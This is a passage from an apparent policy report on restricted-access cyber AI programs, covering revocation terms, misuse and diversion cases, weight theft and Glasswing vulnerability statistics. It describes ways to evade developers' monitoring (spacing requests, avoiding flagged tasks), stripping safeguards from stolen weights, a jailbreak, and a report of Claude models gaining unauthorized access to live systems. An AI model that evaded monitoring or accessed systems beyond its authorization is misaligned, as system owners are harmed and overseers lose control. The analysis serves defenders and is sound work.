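In October, Anthropic reserved the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" without giving grounds. Its current rules allow this "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The newer wording protects members a little more because it requires a reason, but Anthropic still decides whether that reason applies.

OpenAI's contract lets it take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business. Protecting "its business" could cover much more than stopping misuse. OpenAI can demand more documents, add conditions, or suspend or end access without a refund. A customer also commits a material breach if it fails to tell OpenAI in writing about changes to the information on its application form. Read literally, this includes a hospital that replaces its contact person and forgets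 to notify OpenAI in writing.

A user who violates the rules can lose more than program membership, since OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that breaking or circumventing its rules "may mean you lose access to our systems".

Neither company's program terms describe an appeal process. Anthropic doesn't specify whether members it removes can reapply after seven days, as rejected applicants can. OpenAI asks members to report mistaken blocks to its support staff, with the time of the request and a short description of the task. That helps with a single refused request but doesn't provide an independent review of a decision to end access.

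A developer needs to be able to suspend an account immediately, because an attacker could complete an attack while the company reviewed the case. But the need for speed doesn't explain why a member can't have a second person review the decision a week later. A small testing firm could lose its clients over a false alarm and never learn what caused it.

No revocation for misuse at either company appears to be public, and neither has published how many members it has removed. The known losses of access had other causes. In June, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 for everyone in response to the government's order against foreign users, frustrating customers across the cyber and technology sectors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). OpenAI removed some individual Blue accounts because of its own verification error. The absence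 of public cases could mean that misuse is rare, that the companies miss it or that they handle it privately.

### Three cases of misuse

#### An insider at the hospital

Suppose an analyst on the hospital's security team wants to break into a clinic that once fired them. They give Claude a copy of the clinic's code, say it belongs to the hospital, and ask Claude to check whether a login flaw in it is real. Defense Access permits that kind of check, and nothing in the request shows that the analyst has broken the rules.

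Monitoring might detect that the code doesn't resemble the hospital's other projects, or that the analyst works on it only at night. The analyst can make this harder by sending one request a week for 12 weeks, so that any 30-day period contains only four or five. If the clinic discovers the break-in two months after the last request, Anthropic will normally have deleted everything it hadn't flagged, and the hospital would need its own logs to work out what happened.

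Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a warning would go to the hospital. A large bank can send such warnings to a separate team that investigates employees, but at a small hospital the analyst might be the person who reads them.

Once the hospital finds out, it can remove the analyst's access itself. OpenAI's terms would require the hospital to report the misuse immediately, but OpenAI doesn't promise that an organization that reports its own employee will keep its access. A hospital that depends on the model therefore has some reason not to report. A published promise of leniency for prompt reports would reduce that temptation with little downside.

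#### A stolen account

Anyone who steals the hospital's access key can use it until it expires. Defense Access limits such keys to seven days, so one stolen at a random moment has about three and a half days left on average. This limit applies until December 15, when the tier stops allowing these keys.

Phishing-resistant logins stop a thief from tricking an engineer into signing in on a fake website, but they don't stop malware on the engineer's laptop from copying a session that is already logged in. Anthropic requires malware protection on managed devices only for Specialized Access. As a result, many accounts that can get looser safeguards may lack an important defense against session theft.

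After that, the hospital depends on someone noticing unusual behavior. Anthropic says some of the misuse it saw in the months before September involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

The hospital might also have to pay for damage from the thief's attacks. OpenAI makes customers responsible for everything done with their approved credentials, and they must cover other people's claims from "any use" that violates the contract. The wording makes no exception for theft, though a court might read it more narrowly.

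#### A consultant who exceeds permission

Suppose a client lets a testing firm attack 20 of its servers. A tester finds a password that also opens a server belonging to the client's payment company, and logs in to see how far an intruder could get. The tester means no harm and may even think the client would be grateful.

This still breaks the rules. OpenAI's definition of abuse includes dual-use work done "in excess of granted authorization", whatever the motive. Anthropic's approval for managed services wouldn't cover the payment company's server either, because the client doesn't own or operate it. But neither developer routinely has the client's contract, so they may not be able to distinguish the twenty-first server from the other 20 through monitoring. The payment company is more likely to notice, and may call the police before it contacts the AI developer.

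The model could also make the mistake on its own. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the company now requires organizations that evaluate unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use sealed test environments, normally without internet access, and to check the isolation before every test. A penetration tester can't work in a sealed environment because the client's servers are live.

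The firm can instead restrict which addresses its testing machines can reach. Red Team Access already requires controls on outgoing traffic, and the firm could set them to allow only the client's 20 servers and the connection to Claude. The tester would then have to ask a colleague to allow the payment company's server before connecting to it, which would be a good time to phone the client.

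## How restricted tools reach unapproved users

A consultant who logs in to the wrong server has broken the rules, but the developer did at least approve the consultant. Diversion is the passage of a restricted tool or model to people whom its maker never approved. It can happen in several ways:

- Someone copies a program and runs the copy without permission.
- Someone steals or borrows an approved user's credential, such as a password or access key.
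- A supplier with legitimate access fails to control who uses it.
- An approved customer turns out to be a criminal, or to be buying for one.

Verified-access programs for AI models are less than a year old, so they have a short record of diversion. Cobalt Strike, conventional software that its maker also sells only to vetted customers, has a much longer one.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike dates from 2012 and belongs to the security company Fortra. Penetration testers use it to imitate an intruder. It puts a small program called a beacon on a target computer, and the beacon lets the tester study the network and control the computer remotely.

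Criminals want to do the same things without the owner's consent. They stole older versions of the program, altered them to run without Fortra's approval, and traded these "cracked" copies on illegal marketplaces. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes Fortra's customer vetting as stringent, but anyone who downloads a cracked copy bypasses it.

Attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service in 2021. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* reports that the attackers tricked one employee with a phishing email and a poisoned spreadsheet, then moved from hospital to hospital for weeks. By the time they demanded a ransom, they controlled more than 80% of the IT system. Microsoft also reports that hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.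 The users included groups acting for the governments of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran.

Microsoft links cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. The figure covers attacks by ransomware families that criminals have spread with cracked copies or that investigators associate with those copies, so some of the attacks may not have involved Cobalt Strike. The copies also sped up attacks that some gangs could have carried out with other tools.

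#### The court order of March 2023

On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York authorized Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among healthcare organizations, to disrupt the criminals' infrastructure. They could not delete cracked copies from the criminals' own computers, but a beacon needs a server that it receives commands from, and that server is usually hosted by a company that will respond to a complaint.

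The order let the three organizations notify internet providers and national emergency-response teams, which could help take a server offline, cutting the attacker's connection to the infected computers. Their case included copyright claims because the criminals had altered and misused Microsoft's and Fortra's code. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to recover and said it would have to keep acting against them.

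In July 2024, a police investigation called Operation Morpheus, led by the UK's National Crime Agency, flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them, or 86%. By early 2025, Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 domain names. They had reduced the average time between detection and takedown of a malicious server to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

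A week is quick enough to interrupt an attack like the one in Ireland, where intruders spent weeks inside the network, but it may be too slow against a gang that finishes in two days. The gang also keeps its copy of the program, so it can rent another server and start again.

#### What fell by 80%

Fortra's best-known result is an 80% fall over the two years after the crackdown began, but news reports differed on what had fallen. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* referred to malicious use in its headline, while SC Media's *Cobalt Strike abuse by cybercriminals slashed 80%* described 80% fewer unauthorized copies available online.

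Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* is the original source of the claim that 80% fewer unauthorized copies were "observed in the wild". The figure covers only copies that investigators saw, and Fortra does not explain how it counted them, how many there were at the start or whether it searched equally hard throughout. Fortra also says criminals now abuse the tool far less often, but gives no number of attacks.

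These gaps could matter a lot. In an invented example, suppose investigators could see 80% of the copies in use in 2023 and counted 1,000. By 2025 the criminals were hiding their servers better, so investigators could see only 40% and counted 200. The count fell by 80%, but the real number fell by only 60%, from 1,250 to 500. If investigators had instead become better at finding copies, the same fall in the count would have meant a real fall of more than 80%.

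The figure also can't show whether attackers moved to other tools. If a gang replaced Cobalt Strike with another program and attacked as many hospitals as before, Fortra's count would fall as if the gang had stopped its attacks. Fortra and The Record don't address this, though Microsoft predicted in 2023 that the action would force criminals to change their tactics. Settling the question would require a count of every attack tool found in break-ins over the same period.

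Fortra's 80% figure is decent evidence that Cobalt Strike became harder to abuse, even though the company has an interest in saying so, but it is much weaker evidence that hospitals became safer.

### A gang that bought a license

In 2021, Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang with 65 to more than 100 members, got around Fortra's vetting by having a legitimate company secretly buy it a valid Cobalt Strike license. The gang spent $60,000. About half apparently paid for the license, and the rest went to the company. Krebs on Security (2022), a cybercrime news site, reported the purchase after examining almost two years of the gang's leaked internal chats.

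Conti took in at least $180 million that year, about 3,000 times what it spent on the license. Vetting raised the tool's price and slowed the purchase, which took months. The price was trivial for a gang of that size, though it might have deterred a teenager working alone.

Conti had tried a cruder method the year before. *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers*, from the security company Sophos, describes how the gang signed up for a free trial of a Sophos product, then tried to buy the full version as DocSoft, a fictitious company supposedly based in Kyiv. Sophos flagged the account as suspicious. It does not block people like this from free trials, because blocks could also exclude honest users and because it learns from watching what criminals do.

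The evidence Anthropic requires from small testing firms would probably have stopped DocSoft, because a made-up company has no history to check. A genuine testing firm may have years of history, so the same requirement would not have stopped one that had agreed to help a gang for $30,000.

However, that firm would find it harder to supply a gang with access to a hosted model than with Cobalt Strike. A firm that buys a program for a gang only has to hand it over once. With a hosted model, it would have to keep sharing its account or passing on the gang's requests, and each session would give the developer another chance to notice something odd. The account would also be in the firm's name. A corrupt firm would probably want much more than $30,000 to take that risk for a year.

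### Unauthorized access to Mythos Preview

The best-known diversion of a restricted AI model involved Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it and launched Project Glasswing. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen, but the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which make the basic claim fairly convincing.

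A member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group located the model using that person's credentials and information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group guessed the model's web address from what it knew of Anthropic's earlier ones.

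The case combined a misused credential with a supplier's weak controls. Nobody seems to have stolen the password, because its owner belonged to the group. A check that only confirmed the password was valid would have let the group in. To stop the group, the contractor would have needed to limit each worker to the models in their own assignments, or to notice that several people were using one worker's access.

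#### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the launch. VKTR, a site that covers AI at work, reported at the time that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's hacking abilities. No later findings from the investigation appear to be public. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

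The group's forum is for finding out about unreleased AI models, and its members said they acted out of curiosity. They reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not detect them. If that is true, it exposes a weakness in monitoring mainly for dangerous requests, because an outsider who asks for help with a simple website looks like any other user. A criminal could behave the same way for weeks and ask for an exploit only when ready to use it. Monitoring who logs in and from where, as well as what they ask for, would make such users easier to detect.

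The access rules also kept out people with a much better reason to use the model. The forum's members had it before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026).

#### How likely a leak was

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That reasoning is sound, but his further claim that China must already have the model too doesn't follow from a leak to a hobbyists' forum.

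Suppose 5,000 people have access, and each has the same small chance *p* of letting an outsider in during a year, whether by accident or on purpose. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

$$L = 1 - (1 - p)^{5000}$$

If *p* is one in a thousand, a leak is over 99% likely. If training and better logins cut *p* to one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 39%, which is still high for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

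Anthropic limits the number of approved users in its two higher tiers, which keeps down the number of people with access. But a program with 1,000 organizations and 25 users in each would have 25,000 people, and even if each had only a one in ten thousand chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%. A developer that wants to reach most defenders should therefore plan for leaks and put at least as much effort into detecting them as into vetting users.

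### Suspicions about foreign access in June

A more serious allegation followed in June. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reported that the White House restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after suspicions arose that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. An account on the website of Rep. Liccardo, a Democratic member of Congress, adds that the administration had recently become concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos.

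Anthropic instead attributed the order to the reported jailbreak of Fable 5. A jailbreak gets a user past the safeguards on a model they are allowed to use, while a Chinese group using Mythos 5 would have had a model with the cyber safeguards already lifted. The government may have been worried about both, since the Examiner also describes daily talks between Anthropic and officials about the jailbreak.

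No public evidence appears to confirm that a Chinese group used Mythos 5 or that the South Korean company passed it on. The government lifted its controls after 18 days, which would be surprising if it still thought a hostile group had access. The allegation is a reason to ask Anthropic what it found in its logs, but it shouldn't count as a second known diversion.

### Copied software and hosted models

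A criminal with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike has the program itself. The forum's members had only a connection to Mythos Preview, which ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The difference affects what a maker can do about diversion:

| | Cracked Cobalt Strike | Hosted model | Stolen model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the criminal's machines | On the developer's or a cloud partner's servers | On the thief's machines |
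| What the maker can see | Servers that are visible online | Requests and answers, while it keeps records | Nothing directly |
| How the maker can stop it | Get each server taken offline | Close the account or turn off the model | No reliable way |
| What the user keeps afterwards | The program | Answers already received | The model |

A developer can cut off a hosted model quickly. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer on the day the export-control order arrived. By contrast, after two years of lawsuits, police work and complaints to hosting companies, Fortra still found a fifth as many unauthorized copies of its software as before.

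A developer can also remove access selectively. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that Cisco, like Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview in June, while the EU agency ENISA lost access. Fortra can refuse to renew a criminal's license, but it can't selectively disable cracked copies.

But a developer can use this power only after it notices the problem. The forum's members had access to Mythos Preview for at least two weeks, counting from their first use of the model. That isn't comparable to Fortra's average of under a week for taking down a server in the United States, because Fortra starts counting when it detects a server, which a gang may have been using for months by then. Anthropic has not said when it detected the group, so the two companies' reaction times can't be compared.

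Closing an account also doesn't take back what the model has already written. An intruder who used a hospital's account for one night to get working exploits for five flaws could keep using or selling them until the affected organizations installed patches. An exploit is a program that anyone can copy, so the developer then has much the same problem as Fortra. The damage is smaller than if the intruder still had the model, because patches gradually make a fixed set of exploits useless and the intruder can't ask for new ones.

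#### What stolen weights would change

The advantages of hosting depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights. Anyone who copied the weights and had suitable computers could run the model themselves, and the developer could not log their requests or cut off their access.

Someone who stole the model's weights would also avoid most of Anthropic's cyber safeguards. The classifiers are separate systems, so they would not come with the weights. The thief could expect roughly the results that Mythos 5 achieved in Anthropic's tests without the classifiers. Refusals trained into the model would remain at first, but the thief could remove them with further training, much as OpenAI did to make its permissive versions.

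Vetting customers does little to prevent this kind of theft, because even approved customers never receive the weights. The public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 use the same weights, so a thief could do equal damage by copying either one. To protect both, Anthropic has to secure its own systems and those of its cloud partners, and monitor the employees who can access the files.

Stolen model weights would be harder to trace than cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike's implant, Beacon, has to contact a server, which investigators can look for. A thief could run a stolen model on private machines with no internet connection and take only the finished exploits out. Investigators might find the servers used in the attacks that followed without ever learning that the exploits came from a stolen model.

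Running the stolen model would be expensive, however. A foreign intelligence service could afford the specialized computers and staff, but a small gang might struggle to. The stolen model would also become less valuable as other models improved. By November, for example, Opus 5.5 had overtaken Mythos 5.1 on two cyber tests.

No one is publicly known to have stolen a Mythos model's weights. In October, researchers at the security startup Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT records, including job offers and messages between staff. Anthropic said they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it closed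 off the access the same day.

This suggests that an intruder who gets into Anthropic's office systems does not automatically get the model weights. It is much weaker evidence of how well the company could protect them from a state that spent months trying to steal them. Anthropic evidently thinks it has more to do, since securing its weights was one of the main reasons it delayed training its next model in November.

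## What the programs have produced

Whether a restricted model is worth the risk of diversion depends partly on what approved users achieve with it. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The published totals range from 129,000 vulnerabilities found, based on a survey of partners, to 217 fixed, which covers only open-source flaws that Anthropic found with its own models.

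### Five stages of a vulnerability

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, tracks which of them attackers have used. Together they give a count for each stage as of early November:

| Stage | What has happened | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A Claude model suspects a flaw | 37,966 |
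| Validated | An outside security firm has confirmed that the flaw is real | 6,009 |
| Reported | The software's maintainers have received a report | 5,087 |
| Patched | The maintainers have released a fix | 629 |
| Exploited | Attackers are known to have used the flaw | 2 |

A flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, shows why the later stages matter. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. At the candidate stage, the flaw was only an unconfirmed finding from a model. After someone confirmed and reported it, the maintainers released a patch. But a device remains vulnerable to this flaw until its owner installs the patch, and Anthropic's dashboard doesn't count installations.

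Findings don't always pass through the stages in order. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. It also has confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

Counts at the exploited stage should be interpreted differently from counts at the other stages. A low count might mean that maintainers patched the flaws in time, that attackers had easier ways in, or that nobody noticed the attacks.

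### What Glasswing's partners found

In May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems with the model, 400 of them serious. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

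Mozilla's result is the stronger of the two because it counts fixes. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the model, since Mozilla may have used more staff time or computing power on the second search, and its engineers had learned from the first.

Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times its usual number of patches, another sign that partners were making repairs. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This is one of the few results with a dollar value, though the bank's other controls might also have caught the transfer.

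Anthropic later surveyed its partners. Todd reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious. Only some partners supplied data, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The survey is therefore good evidence that the partners found many flaws, but it can't show what share they fixed.

Even the total could be too low or too high. It leaves out whatever the other partners found, but it may count some flaws twice if several partners scanned the same shared library. The partners also verified their own findings, and a large software company may apply a stricter standard than a bank.

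### Anthropic's search of open-source software

While its partners worked on their own code, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, the model had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them serious. Six outside firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the candidates rated serious. They confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6%) and 1,094 as both real and serious (62.4%).

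Anthropic applied the second percentage to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate assumes that the assessed findings were typical of the rest. If the reviewers had started with the most convincing ones, the real number would be lower.

Far fewer flaws had reached the later stages. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were still new, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many already had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

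Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's first figures for flaws of every severity. They make it possible to see what changed by November:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
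| Reported flaws not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled because Anthropic was sending reports faster than maintainers could fix them. Neither share shows how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, since some reports were only days old when each share was measured. A better measure would follow a single batch, such as all the flaws reported in June, and count how many had patches after 90 days.

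### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

The harshest published assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity. He used Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public part of the dashboard, to compare 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, and called the result "a staggering failure".

The result depends heavily on which findings he divides by:

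| Findings included | Number | Share marked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 | 0.57% |
| All ledger entries | 7,349 | 3.0% |
| Ledger entries without duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 | 4.1% |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the first share as less than 0.5%, which is slightly too low. That share is also the least informative of the three, because it includes flaws that maintainers had not been told about and so can't be blamed for leaving unfixed. The last share is fairer to them, although Anthropic had not yet reported 193 of those 5,276 flaws.

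Most of the 7,349 ledger entries reveal very little, although Garrity describes them all as "made public". An entry begins as a hash, a short code computed from the details of a finding. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed those details. Anthropic names the project and the type of bug only at the end of the disclosure window, the time it gives maintainers before publishing.

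#### Why 217 is probably too low

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's numbers with the dashboard and found that Anthropic counted 629 patched flaws, of which the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. The 629 include any flaw for which maintainers have released a fix since the report, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

The choice of count also changes the trend. Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November, while the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully enough (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). If so, the figure of 217 may also be unreliable.

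His own tracking also suggests that developers had fixed more than 217 flaws. By November he had found 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue for flaws attributable to Anthropic, and developers usually publish such an entry when they have a fix. In April, VulnCheck had found 40 entries crediting Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

Using the dashboard's number raises the share of reported flaws that have a patch from about 4% to about 12%. Garrity's broader complaint still holds, because nearly nine in ten reported flaws had no known patch.

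#### Duplicates and false alarms

The ledger had two duplicates in September and 1,654 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the increase mostly shows that Anthropic had not sorted its results well. It had already sent many of the repeats to maintainers, who presumably spent time on them. Garrity took the increase as confirmation of his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them, but the definition doesn't cover flaws that other people found or fixed.

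Other cases support Garrity's warning better. He found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw for which another finder, AISLE, had provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

He also questions how 94.2% of the findings can be real when Anthropic has withdrawn or merged so many. The percentage covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. It includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it measures how often the model finds a real bug. That is a much easier standard than finding a new vulnerability that needs fixing.

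### Why the survey and the ledger don't fit together

The survey's 129,000 vulnerabilities are flaws that partners found and verified themselves, while the ledger's 217 fixes are for flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software. Dividing the fixes by the vulnerabilities, which gives less than 0.2%, therefore does not produce a meaningful repair rate. When Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, neither the flaw nor the fix appears in the ledger.

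Early press coverage mixed up the partners' count of flaws with Anthropic's open-source count. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* placed the 10,000 flaws in open-source projects and said that only 97 had patches, a rate of about 1%. The 10,000 came from the partners, while the 97 were fixes to the 1,596 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, so the correct rate was 6.1%.

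Partners probably fix a larger share of their flaws than open-source maintainers do, because they have paid staff and control their own release schedules. Mozilla's 271 fixes are consistent with this, but Mozilla may not be typical, since a company that fixed everything it found has more reason to announce it than one with a long backlog. Anthropic could settle this by asking every partner how many flaws it had confirmed and how many it had patched by the same date.

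### How serious the flaws are

In September, Garrity compared severity ratings for ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories.

Maintainers often have information that a model reading the code lacks. Suppose Claude finds that a specially made file can crash a program that converts X-ray images. The flaw could be serious if strangers can upload files to the converter. But if only the hospital's own scanners can send it files, an attacker would first have to break into a scanner, and the maintainers might reasonably call the flaw minor.

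Maintainers can also be wrong, or prefer not to draw attention to a critical flaw in their own work, so the gap isn't a precise measure of Claude's error. However, the outside firms' results in May also suggested that Claude overrates severity, since they confirmed only 62.4% of the findings Mythos Preview had rated serious. A hospital deciding what to patch first should therefore wait for the maintainers' rating if it can. Anthropic's totals of serious flaws are also less reliable when they use only Claude's ratings.

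### Flaws that attackers have used

Todd reports that by September, attackers had used only two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or Project Glasswing. One, in the website-publishing software Ghost, let an attacker read a site's database without logging in. The other, in the file-sharing program Rejetto HTTP File Server, let an attacker forge a logged-in session. By November, VulnCheck's list of these flaws had grown to 442, but attackers had still used only two.

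According to VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws (1.3%) were exploited, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. At that rate, about six of Anthropic's 442 flaws should have been exploited. There would be two or fewer by chance about 7% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that attackers are less interested in Anthropic's flaws than in others. Many of the 442 were also new, and attackers may still use them against organizations that are slow to install patches.

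Garrity uses the low number to argue against Anthropic's warnings about a dangerous new era. The number does suggest that attackers are not yet making heavy use of these particular flaws, but it should also be low if the program finds flaws early and gets them patched. Nobody can tell how many attacks the program prevented without knowing which of the 442 flaws an attacker would otherwise have found.

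### Human review and the open-source scanner

Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step" in its process. It had reviewed about 6,000 findings by October, or about 1,000 a month. Its models added nearly 12,000 candidates between early September and early November, or about 6,000 a month. At those rates, the backlog of unreviewed findings grows by about 5,000 a month.

This is partly because models improved much faster than the number of reviewers grew. Anthropic notes that the best models' scores on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

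In October it responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. The service accepts established projects whose security matters to many others, and maintainers have to opt in. They can tell the scanner which parts of the code to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports if they fall behind.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the scanner for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, but it means the most understaffed projects, which may have the most flaws, are the least able to use it.

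#### Two opposite experiences

Anthropic had penetration testers check 97 findings rated serious from an early version of the scanner. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's unreviewed reports were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer could verify the flaw immediately.

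The results for curl were much worse. The curl team confirmed one minor vulnerability from the May scan, and the other findings were three false alarms and an ordinary bug. By November 6, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine were still awaiting a decision.

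Only six of the 25 decided reports, or 24%, described a vulnerability, while the testers had found that 96 of 97 findings were real. Different standards probably explain some of the gap. A tester can confirm that a program crashes, but curl's maintainers also have to decide whether an attacker could cause the crash in a way the project promises to prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner can misunderstand a project's security assumptions. The tested findings had also all been rated serious, and they came from 48 projects, most of which have probably had less scrutiny than curl.

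But OpenSSL has had plenty of scrutiny too, and its engineers liked the reports. Two projects aren't enough to show which experience is more common. Anthropic could show this by publishing the share of reports that maintainers accept for each project in the scanner, at least after those projects have fixed the flaws.

On October 26, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. People who find one must now post it publicly, where an attacker can read it before curl has a fix. KIberblick reports that the project made the change because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources, so Anthropic was only part of the cause.

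A slower approach can get a much larger share of flaws fixed. KIberblick's publisher runs its own AI-assisted search, which checks every finding and prepares a demonstration before contacting the maintainers. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is about 96 fixes, or 15% of Anthropic's total of 629, from 2% as many reports. These are the publisher's figures for its own service, and 15 projects are easier to look after than 680.

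#### Shorter deadlines from January 2027

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also cuts the time maintainers have before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent on or after January 1. The company reasons that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw won't stay secret for three months. Anthropic says it is already seeing more rediscovery.

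Shortening the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 could leave many more flaws public without a patch. Suppose a maintainer can fix two serious flaws a month and receives reports of ten on the same day. The maintainer could fix six of them in 90 days, so four would become public without a patch, compared with eight under a 30-day window.

Anthropic plans to avoid this by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many findings, and by including patches where it can. It will also negotiate longer schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner have no such deadline. Whether the new windows speed up repairs will depend mostly on how well Anthropic keeps to the agreed pace.

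The company has not always enforced the old 90-day limit. In November, some serious flaws it had reported were past that deadline but still not public. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

### Uptake and results in other programs

The number of members is even further removed from results than the number of candidates, because an approved team may never use its access. Glasswing had reached about 200 organizations by June. OpenAI's April target was thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but a target doesn't show how many it approved or what they did.

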